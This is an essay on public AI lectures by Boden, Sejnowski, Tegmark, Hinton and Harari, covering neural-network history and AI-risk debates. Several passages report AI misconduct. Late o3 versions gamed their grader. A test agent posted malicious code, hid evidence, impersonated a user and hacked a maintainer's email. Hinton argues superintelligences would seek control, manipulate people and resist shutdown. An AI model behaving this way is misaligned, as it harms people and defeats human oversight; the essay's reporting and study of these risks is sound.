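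The writer Calum Chace was in the audience and recorded Boden's examples. In one, a young man can pick 30 pounds of blackberries in a day and a young woman can pick 20. A computer asked how much they will pick together answers 50, while adults smile and suggest it may be a good deal less. Boden also told a joke that her small granddaughter loved, in which two robbers in an underwear shop are "a pair of nickers". The girl enjoyed the adults' mock outrage without understanding the joke, and Boden said no AI system could understand it either.

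She had said that programs could recognise animal faces only from the front. Several listeners objected that this was out of date, because Google's and Facebook's systems could now do so from any angle. Others doubted her argument about relevance, and a vigorous debate followed.

Boden was persuasive about what programs could not do in 2015. But Chace understood her to be ruling out human-level AI for the next century, and a list of what programs failed at then can't support that prediction. The obstacles she described were also hardest for programs that rely on people to write their rules. A program that learns from examples might learn what is relevant without anyone defining it.

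Boden worried about unemployment, computer companions and autonomous robots, some of them military. She thought the Singularity was illusory, but was glad that fear of it had made AI researchers take these dangers seriously. The audience largely agreed with her about jobs. In the British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence*, she argued that robots won't take over because they won't be intelligent enough and won't want to, since "they do what they are designed to do". But she added that they might solve a problem in ways "which don't suit us". Russell described much the same danger, so she differed from him mainly over how capable the machines would become.

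### Sejnowski on why neural networks took so long

By 2017 programs that learn from examples had overtaken hand-written ones at recognising speech and images. On 2 May Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in California, lectured on "Deep Learning: Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Intelligence" (Sejnowski 2017). According to the abstract, the lecture was meant to explain why neural networks had needed decades to reach human levels and which industries they would disrupt. The university published the recording without a transcript, but he gave the same account to a summer course the next year, and the details below come from that talk.

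Sejnowski (2018) recalled in *The Deep Learning Revolution* that the founders of AI were engineers who did not study the brain. They thought vision would be so easy that the AI laboratory at MIT gave it to undergraduates as a summer project, but it turned out to be very hard. If a program compares pictures by laying one over another, a zebra finch matches a different species in the same pose better than it matches another zebra finch in a different pose. Engineers therefore had to work out the distinctive features of each object by hand. Adding one category took a couple of person-years, and error rates fell by about half a percent a year.

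The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had proposed an alternative in the 1950s. His perceptron, a model of a single neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Whenever it gets an example wrong, a simple rule adjusts the weights. One such program learned to tell men's faces from women's about as well as the people in Sejnowski's laboratory did.

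But a perceptron can separate two categories only if a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can divide them. It therefore can't learn "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. With both inputs off the output must be 0, so *t* can't be negative. With one input on the output must be 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. Then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. A middle layer of two units solves the problem:

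| Inputs | First unit: at least one on | Second unit: both on | Output: first but not second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the single layer had this limit. They also guessed that nobody would find a way to train several layers. Sejnowski blamed this guess for the loss of a generation, because money and jobs went to hand-written programs instead.

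In the early 1980s he and Geoffrey Hinton proved the guess wrong with the Boltzmann machine. They showed the network examples and measured how often each pair of connected units was on together. Then they disconnected the inputs and outputs, let the network run freely, as if asleep, and measured again. They changed the weight of each connection in proportion to the difference. For instance, if two units were on together 70% of the time with examples and 50% of the time when the network ran freely, the connection between them would grow stronger.

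The method worked on toy problems like exclusive-or, but slowly. Sejnowski said that success on real problems required computers a million times faster, far more example images, and better ways to stop a network from merely memorising them. In 2012 Hinton and two students cut the error on a large image collection by 20%, which Sejnowski compared to 40 years of progress at the old rate.

Sejnowski took some general principles from the brain: use many simple units, connect them densely and let them learn by changing the connections. The resemblance is closest in vision, where the early stages of both the visual cortex and image-recognition networks respond to simple features such as edges, and later stages respond to whole objects. But he admitted that most of the successful learning methods are "not very biological", because they send errors backwards through the network.

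Critics thought that deep learning left out too much. Shanahan ran DeepMind's Atari program in his own laboratory and watched it play Space Invaders badly for hours before it became very good. Shanahan (2018) concluded in *The Space of Possible Minds* that it had no real understanding of the game, because it lacked people's ability to think in terms of objects and rules that they can reuse elsewhere. He hoped to combine neural networks with older, logic-based AI. The neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen, in *What's Missing in Deep Learning*, pointed to the brain's use of feedback and its ability to redirect information. Developers have since partly reproduced this redirection with transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, which determine for each word which other words to draw on. But they did not copy this design from the brain, and they have improved it largely by training bigger networks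 on more data.

Sejnowski was much less worried than Shanahan about where this might lead. In a 2018 interview excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he argued that hype about killer AI made people overlook exciting possibilities. According to the summary of a 2020 lecture, *The Deep Learning Revolution*, he wanted people to confront the problems of privacy, bias and jobs.

### Tegmark on what comes after

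Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and was also a CSER adviser. He thought that people already talked enough about jobs and weapons. In *Life 3.0*, the abstract of his lecture on 29 October, Tegmark (2017) wrote that the "elephant in the room" was what happens "once machines outsmart us at all tasks". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Life 3.0* lists the lecture as part of the Blavatnik series, so the series must have begun by 2017, two years before Matheny's lecture.

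Tegmark named the lecture after his new book. The lecture's recording has no transcript either, but he summarised the book's argument in a 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*. In his terms, Life 1.0, such as bacteria, can't learn during its lifetime. People are Life 2.0 because they can learn languages and skills, which he compared to installing new software. Life 3.0, which doesn't exist yet, could redesign its hardware too. Pacemakers and cochlear implants may already have made us Life 2.1.

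He saw no law of physics against machines that are better than people at everything, and thought such machines could set off the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good had described. Like Russell, he thought the danger was value misalignment. People learned to handle fire and cars by making mistakes and then inventing fire extinguishers and seat belts, but a single mistake with a superintelligence could be the last, so he wanted the safety work done before anyone built one.

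In particular, he wanted researchers to find out how to make machines understand human goals, adopt them and keep them as the machines become more capable. He also called for limits on autonomous weapons, for sharing the wealth from AI so that everyone is better off, and for a public discussion of what kind of future people want.

Some people think hypothetical worries about superintelligence distract from problems that already exist, as the University of Oxford noted in a discussion of AI ethics. Boden's experience suggests the opposite, since she credited those worries with getting attention for the problems she cared about. It is harder to say who would act on Tegmark's public discussion. If companies and armed forces race as Shanahan feared, they may build the machines before the public has agreed on anything.

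CSER's page for the lecture quotes Rees, Tallinn, Hawking and Musk, but they were praising the book, not the lecture.

### A company panel, data religion and nuclear weapons

Three other speakers dealt with narrower questions. On 22 January 2016, Kay Firth-Butterfield described the ethics panel she led at the AI company Lucid (*Lucid AI’s Ethics Advisory Panel*). To keep the panel independent, the company gave it a separate budget and had her report to the chairman of the board instead of the chief executive, according to Elektor's *Ethics Advisory Panel Guides AI into the World*.

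In his September lecture, *The Rise of Data Religion*, Harari (2016) described a new faith from Silicon Valley that treats organisms as algorithms. He argued that once an algorithm understands people better than they understand themselves, authority will pass to it and elections will seem as obsolete as rain dances.

On 25 September 2017, Heather Roff lectured on the modernisation of the American nuclear arsenal, which was expected to cost more than a trillion dollars. In the abstract, *Nukes of Hazard*, she singled out the risks of using automation and AI for surveillance, early warning and advice to commanders.

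### Was human-level AI near?

Shanahan told his audience in 2015 that human-level AI would be "increasingly likely but still not certain" by 2100, and three years later he still thought it was a long way off. Boden did not expect it within a century. Tegmark said in his TED talk that most AI researchers expected it within decades. Sejnowski does not seem to have given a date.

So far events have favored Tegmark. In a University of Sussex interview titled *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*, Boden applied the phrase to the idea that a machine could ever have a rich and subtle conversation with an educated person. As of late 2026, people have such conversations with chatbots every day. Chatbots can also explain the joke about the knickers and guess why the blackberry pickers might come home with less than 50 pounds. The semantic web never arrived on the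 scale its supporters hoped for, but this hardly mattered, because language models learned from ordinary text. AI systems now also write complex software and prove new theorems. It is still debatable whether this amounts to human-level AI, and Boden's century has 89 years left, but the obstacles she named no longer give much reason to expect human-level AI to take that long.

Her claim that machines do only what they are designed to do has also held up badly. In experiments by Højmark and colleagues, late versions of o3 often pleased their grader rather than their developers, though nobody had designed them to do so.

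Neither of Shanahan's options for whether such machines would resemble human minds quite describes what developers built. They trained machines on human writing instead of copying the brain, and the results talk very much like people. It is unclear whether these machines feel anything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness*, a 2026 book draft, that experts don't know whether AI systems are conscious and that society won't know either. Shanahan expected that people would be able to answer the question once they lived with sophisticated AI, but that hasn't happened yet.

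The speakers' advice followed partly from their forecasts. Shanahan wanted some resources for research on the risks and hoped there would be "many decades" to do it. Tegmark wanted much more safety research immediately, which looks wiser given how much has happened since. But Boden was right to put computer companions on her list in 2015. Schwitzgebel now worries that people will put artificial lovers and children ahead of real ones, and sacrifice human interests for machines that may feel nothing.

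## Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and Yuval Noah Harari in 2024

On 25 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who worked with Sejnowski on the Boltzmann machine, gave a CSER public lecture called "Two Paths to Intelligence". According to the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), he had announced a few weeks earlier that he was leaving Google, citing concerns about the risks from AI. That centre and Cambridge's Department of Engineering co-hosted the lecture.

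This lecture is easily confused with two other events. The next evening Hinton gave an interview at King's College, where he had been a student. The college's entrepreneurship centre advertised it as *A Conversation with the Godfather of AI, Geoffrey Hinton* (King's E-Lab, 2023). On 10 July he gave a conference keynote with the same title as the CSER lecture, but its abstract, *Plenary* (Hinton, 2023), is largely about whether language models understand what they are saying. A long article in the New Statesman (2023) describes a packed hall at King's and doesn't mention the CSER lecture. CSER posted its own recording of the lecture but gave no attendance figure.

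### Knowledge that dies with the hardware

In his abstract for CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton begins with the purpose of digital computers, which is to let a person tell them exactly what to do. The same program has to give the same result on every machine, so the chips must be made very precisely and run at voltages high enough to keep each 0 distinct from each 1. This takes a lot of energy, but it separates the software from the hardware and lets it run on other machines.

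A machine that learns what to do might not need such precision. Engineers could build a neural network from analog parts, using voltages to represent the activity of its units and conductances to represent its weights. The current through a part is its voltage times its conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. Voltages of 0.2 and 0.5 across conductances of 3 and 2, for example, give a total current of 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6. The circuit does the same multiplying and adding that a digital chip does with many switching operations. The brain, which is also analog, runs on about 20 watts, while training a large language model takes megawatts, each enough to power 50,000 brains.

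Cheap analog parts all differ slightly. A network could learn to exploit the quirks of its own parts, but its weights would then be useless in any other machine. Hinton called this mortal computation. In his December 2022 paper on the Forward-Forward algorithm, he wrote that such a computation "is mortal: it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). A new machine could learn to imitate an old one's outputs before the old one failed, but Hinton compared this to education, which he called slow and painful.

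Analog hardware also rules out backpropagation, the best known way to train a neural network. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, so that an input of 1 gives 6, and the right answer is 5. Lowering the first weight by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.3, because the second weight triples the effect. Calculating this requires knowing that the second weight is 3. On an analog chip it might actually be 2.7 or 3.4, and in a network with many layers such errors would compound.

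One could instead change a weight slightly, see whether the output improves, and go on to the next weight, but a network with a trillion weights would need a trillion trials for each step. The Forward-Forward algorithm avoids both problems. It gives the network real examples and fake ones, and each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real ones and weakly to the fakes. These adjustments don't require knowledge of how the other layers work. On the small problems Hinton tried, however, the algorithm was somewhat slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well.

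Hinton had spent years looking for a learning procedure that a brain could use, but everything he tried fell further behind backpropagation as the networks grew. In early 2023 he began to suspect that backpropagation was better than whatever the brain does. That is a guess, since nobody knows how the brain learns, and it may use a good analog procedure that researchers have not found. *Mortal Computation* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same distinction, arguing that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation because intelligent behaviour is closely tied to staying alive in a dangerous environment. So far, ordinary digital systems have kept improving without mortal computation.

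### What identical copies can share

Hinton's other argument was that digital systems can pool what they learn. Developers can run many copies of one network, give each copy different data, and average the changes to their weights. Here is an invented example with two copies and three weights:

| | Starting value | Change in copy A | Change in copy B | Average change | New value in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
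| Weight 1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.00 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| Weight 2 | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.35 |
| Weight 3 | 0.10 | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.06 | 0.16 |

Both copies now have some of what each learned. This works because each weight does the same job in both. No connection in one person's brain corresponds exactly to a connection in another's, so people have to use language to share what they learn.

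In another lecture, according to the online notes *Hinton*, he estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while copies of a network share trillions of bits each time they synchronise. For example, if a network has a trillion weights and each change is stored in 16 bits, one exchange carries 16 trillion bits, as much as 160 billion sentences, which would take about 25,000 years to say at one sentence every five seconds.

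But this comparison exaggerates the advantage. The copies start out identical, so their weight changes can't contain more information about the world than the data they have learned from. A copy that has read a million words, at roughly 10 bits per word, can give the others at most 10 million bits of new information, or 100,000 sentences. The real advantage is that each copy benefits from text it hasn't read. If 1,000 copies read a million words each, every copy benefits from a billion words, which would take a person about 23 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

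Hinton concluded that large digital systems are probably far better than biological ones at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us". The claim about knowledge is hard to dispute, but the claim about intelligence needs more support, because people learn many things from far fewer examples than a network needs. Hinton pointed out that language models have about a hundredth as many connections as a brain yet contain much more knowledge than any person, which suggests that backpropagation packs knowledge into connections very efficiently. But the models were trained on vastly more text than any person has read, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their success comes from the learning procedure.

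### From knowledge to control

A library contains more knowledge than any person without being dangerous, so Hinton needed a further argument to show that intelligent systems would be. His abstract doesn't include one. According to a summary of the recording, he told the audience that superintelligent systems would probably seek control because it would help them achieve their other goals, as Russell had argued. He wanted companies to put as much effort into safety as into making the systems more capable.

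He has since explained how such a goal might arise. An AI agent that books your holiday is more useful if it can set its own subgoals, such as finding a flight and a hotel, and gaining more control could become one of those subgoals. A few days after the Cambridge events, Hinton told the New Statesman that people would not be able to switch the machines off, because "you will be completely dependent on it by then". He also expected the machines to be very good at manipulation and to hide how clever they were. His best idea was to keep them dependent on people too. He said he wasn't confident in any of these conclusions, only that there was "not nothing to worry about".

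In a lecture at Oxford in February 2024, Hinton added competition to the argument. Gardels, editor of the magazine *Noema*, reported Hinton's view that when superintelligences compete, those that grab the most resources will become the smartest, so evolution will favor the aggressive ones. This would require systems that can obtain computing power for themselves. For now, developers decide which models get more of it, and they mostly choose the ones that customers find useful.

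Hinton recognised in Cambridge that copying also has a safety advantage. Developers can freeze a network's weights and test it for bias as often as they like, which nobody can do with a person. A mortal computer would be much harder to study because there would be no second copy to experiment on.

### LeCun, Chomsky and Hinton's replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He thought current AI systems were "missing something big" because they did not understand how the world works, as babies and animals do. He called an AI takeover very unlikely and said it would be fairly easy to prevent by giving machines an objective that deters them from causing harm. After Hinton spoke in Cambridge, LeCun tweeted that his friend had been thinking about these things for only a couple of months.

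That last remark was unfair, because Hinton had already told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. His forecast changed in 2023, whereas in 2015 he hadn't expected AI to match the brain before 2070. To LeCun's view that a system must act on the world to understand it, Hinton replied, "That's awfully tough on astrophysicists. They can't act on black holes." This only partly answers LeCun, because astrophysicists handled physical objects as children. Hinton agreed that handling objects changes one's understanding of them a lot, and he expected AI systems to get robot bodies.

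Bengio answered LeCun's proposal for prevention by telling the New Statesman that it is very hard to write an objective that does exactly what you want, because the system usually finds loopholes. The o3 results support him, as does a case that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, described on stage with Hinton in Toronto in November 2026. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. Field (2026) reported in *‘Sock puppets’* that the agent then hid the evidence, posed as a satisfied user to pressure the software's maintainer, and hacked the maintainer's email. Nobody had given it deception as a goal. It was trying to finish a task and a human was in the way, which is how Hinton thought the trouble would start, though on a far smaller scale than a takeover.

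In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, the linguist Noam Chomsky and two co-authors made a different objection, that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but can't explain, and so lack real understanding. Hinton paraphrased this as calling them a cheap statistical trick, and replied that a cheap trick wouldn't account for their ability to answer almost any question. He gave GPT-4 a puzzle about a house whose rooms are blue, white or yellow. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 said to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

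One puzzle can't settle what understanding is, but the argument about danger doesn't depend on settling it. Hinton's Toronto colleague Roger Grosse, who had helped persuade him that the risk was serious, said that whether powerful AI systems are conscious makes no difference to the threat. Similarly, if a machine reliably finds ways to achieve its goals, people have reason to worry whether or not Chomsky would say it understands. LeCun's objection matters more, because a machine that lacked something big would fail at practical tasks. Since 2023 AI systems have overcome many of the limits that sceptics pointed to, though LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better than most.

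### Hinton's later warnings

Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024 and has kept giving versions of the lecture, including the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in June 2025. His estimates of the risk are hard to reconcile. He once put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, explaining that his own guess was 50%, because nobody knew, but that he had lowered it out of respect for people who thought they did. In a July 2025 interview, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. But the headline of an October 2026 interview by Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quoted him as saying that he was not a doomer and saw a 1% chance that AI "will destroy us".

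A month later, Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he said there was "a significant chance of that". Perhaps he considers 1% significant, which would be reasonable when the stakes are this high. Either way, his reasons deserve more attention than these numbers, which reflect his mood more than a calculation.

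His recommendations have become firmer. He told Kennedy that he wanted to slow development, and he doubted that Anthropic was right to continue for fear that China would get there first. He also thought far too little effort was going into learning to share the planet with a superintelligence. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). In November he said that people might turn out to have been better off without AI. He also warned that it could cause a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary failure of power or financial systems (Booth 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*).

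In Toronto, Hinton compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He and Christiano called reinforcement learning from human feedback a temporary band-aid, because a system that produces answers people like may not share their goals. Christiano, who helped invent the method, went further than Hinton and called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high".

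### Harari on war

Harari returned to CSER on a Tuesday in February 2024 to lecture on "Disruption, Democracy and the Global Order", with King's College as co-host. Rees introduced him and announced that Harari was joining CSER as a research fellow. Rees called the audience large, but CSER's report of the evening has no attendance figure. The fullest account is a machine-generated transcript, *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order*, whose exact wording is unreliable because it contains errors such as "Caesar" for CSER.

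Harari named three threats to human survival: ecological collapse, technologies such as AI, and global war. He spent most of his 20 minutes on war because he thought it was the key to the other two. A united humanity has the resources and wisdom to handle AI and the environment, he argued, but countries at war will spend their money and attention on fighting each other. He suggested that the Third World War might have begun when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and that people might not realise it, just as many in 1939 didn't realise they were living through the Second. If it had begun, he saw no chance of preventing an AI catastrophe until the war stopped.

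He thought it could be stopped, at least in Ukraine. Europe and the United States together have more than 20 times Russia's GDP, so they could give Ukraine enough support to convince Russia that it can't win. Only then, he thought, would serious peace talks begin. More generally, he rejected the "realist" view that countries must always compete for power. Armies once took more than half of most state budgets, but in the early 21st century governments spent about 7% of their budgets on their armed forces and 10% on health care.

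These figures are weaker evidence for peace than they seem. Modern governments spend far more on pensions, schools and hospitals than kings did, so a country can spend a smaller share of its budget on a bigger army. But the figures still show that war is no longer the main thing states do.

Matthew Connelly, then CSER's director, pushed back, suggesting that a conflict might worsen some threats and ease others. War damages the environment, he said, but it can also shrink the economy, and the last real progress on climate change had come when COVID-19 shut economies down. He had just heard an estimate that even a blockade of Taiwan could cost 10% of world GDP. He agreed with Harari about AI, because a war would probably speed up its military development. Harari accepted that the threats sometimes counteract each other.

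Connelly's example shows only a brief benefit, as emissions rose again once economies reopened. The Cold War gives a better reason to think that rivals could agree on a shared danger like AI during a conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed more arms treaties while fighting each other through allies. Open war between the great powers would be different, however.

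### An alien invasion

Harari made a similar point in the discussion. Gillian Tett, the head of King's College, asked what could make countries cooperate, short of an invasion by Martians. Harari said the existential threats were the Martians, and that for him AI stood for "alien intelligence". He argued that the word "artificial" suggests something people control, whereas AI makes decisions in a radically unfamiliar way and might escape control. In that case, none of Russia, America or China would win. He compared this to the fear of mutual destruction, which he credited with preventing a third world war in the 1950s or 1960s.

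Taken with his lecture, this is nearly circular, because countries need peace to deal with AI and may need the fear of AI to make peace. It could still work if the fear comes first. Hinton has also hoped that America and China might cooperate on AI as the superpowers did on nuclear weapons, though he noted that atom bombs had few good uses and AI has many. Connelly saw another difficulty in that some people would welcome the invaders, and he compared these people to religious movements that looked forward to the end of the world. Harari agreed that dreams of a perfect world are extremely dangerous.

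Hinton's lecture gives a better reason than Harari did for calling chatbots "alien", which is a strange word for something that sounds so human. The model behind a chatbot can be copied or averaged with a thousand others, which has never been possible with an animal's mind. Hinton now speaks of "alien beings" too.

A student asked Harari how the world might get from the AI of 2024 to something safe. Harari thought fixed regulations would fail because nobody could foresee the dangers. He said AI was still at the stage of an amoeba and might need only a couple of decades to become a *Tyrannosaurus rex*. He wanted "living institutions" that could react as the technology changed, with staff as good as those of the AI companies and enough public trust to act. He also pointed out that American law already treats corporations as persons, so an AI that ran a corporation could own money and donate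 it to politicians in exchange for more rights.

The last question was about animals. Harari answered that intelligence is the ability to solve problems, consciousness is the ability to feel, and computers have only intelligence, as far as anyone knows. His worst case was a superintelligence that spread through the universe and felt nothing. "We are still on the same team as the worms," he said, according to the transcript. Hinton disagrees about computers and thinks that AI systems that can see as well as read may already have subjective experience.

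Kleiner has used Hinton's own idea of mortal computation to argue against him. Some animals are presumably conscious, although nobody could run a computer program on them. Kleiner argues that if consciousness is a computation, it can't be a program and must be mortal. On this argument, today's AI systems are probably not conscious, because they are all programs. But a simple calculator can add without being able to run programs, and a program can add too. Kleiner could reply that the calculator and the program carry out different computations with the same result, but then somebody has to show that the difference matters for feeling. Kleiner also grants that an ordinary computer might be able to realise a mortal computation.
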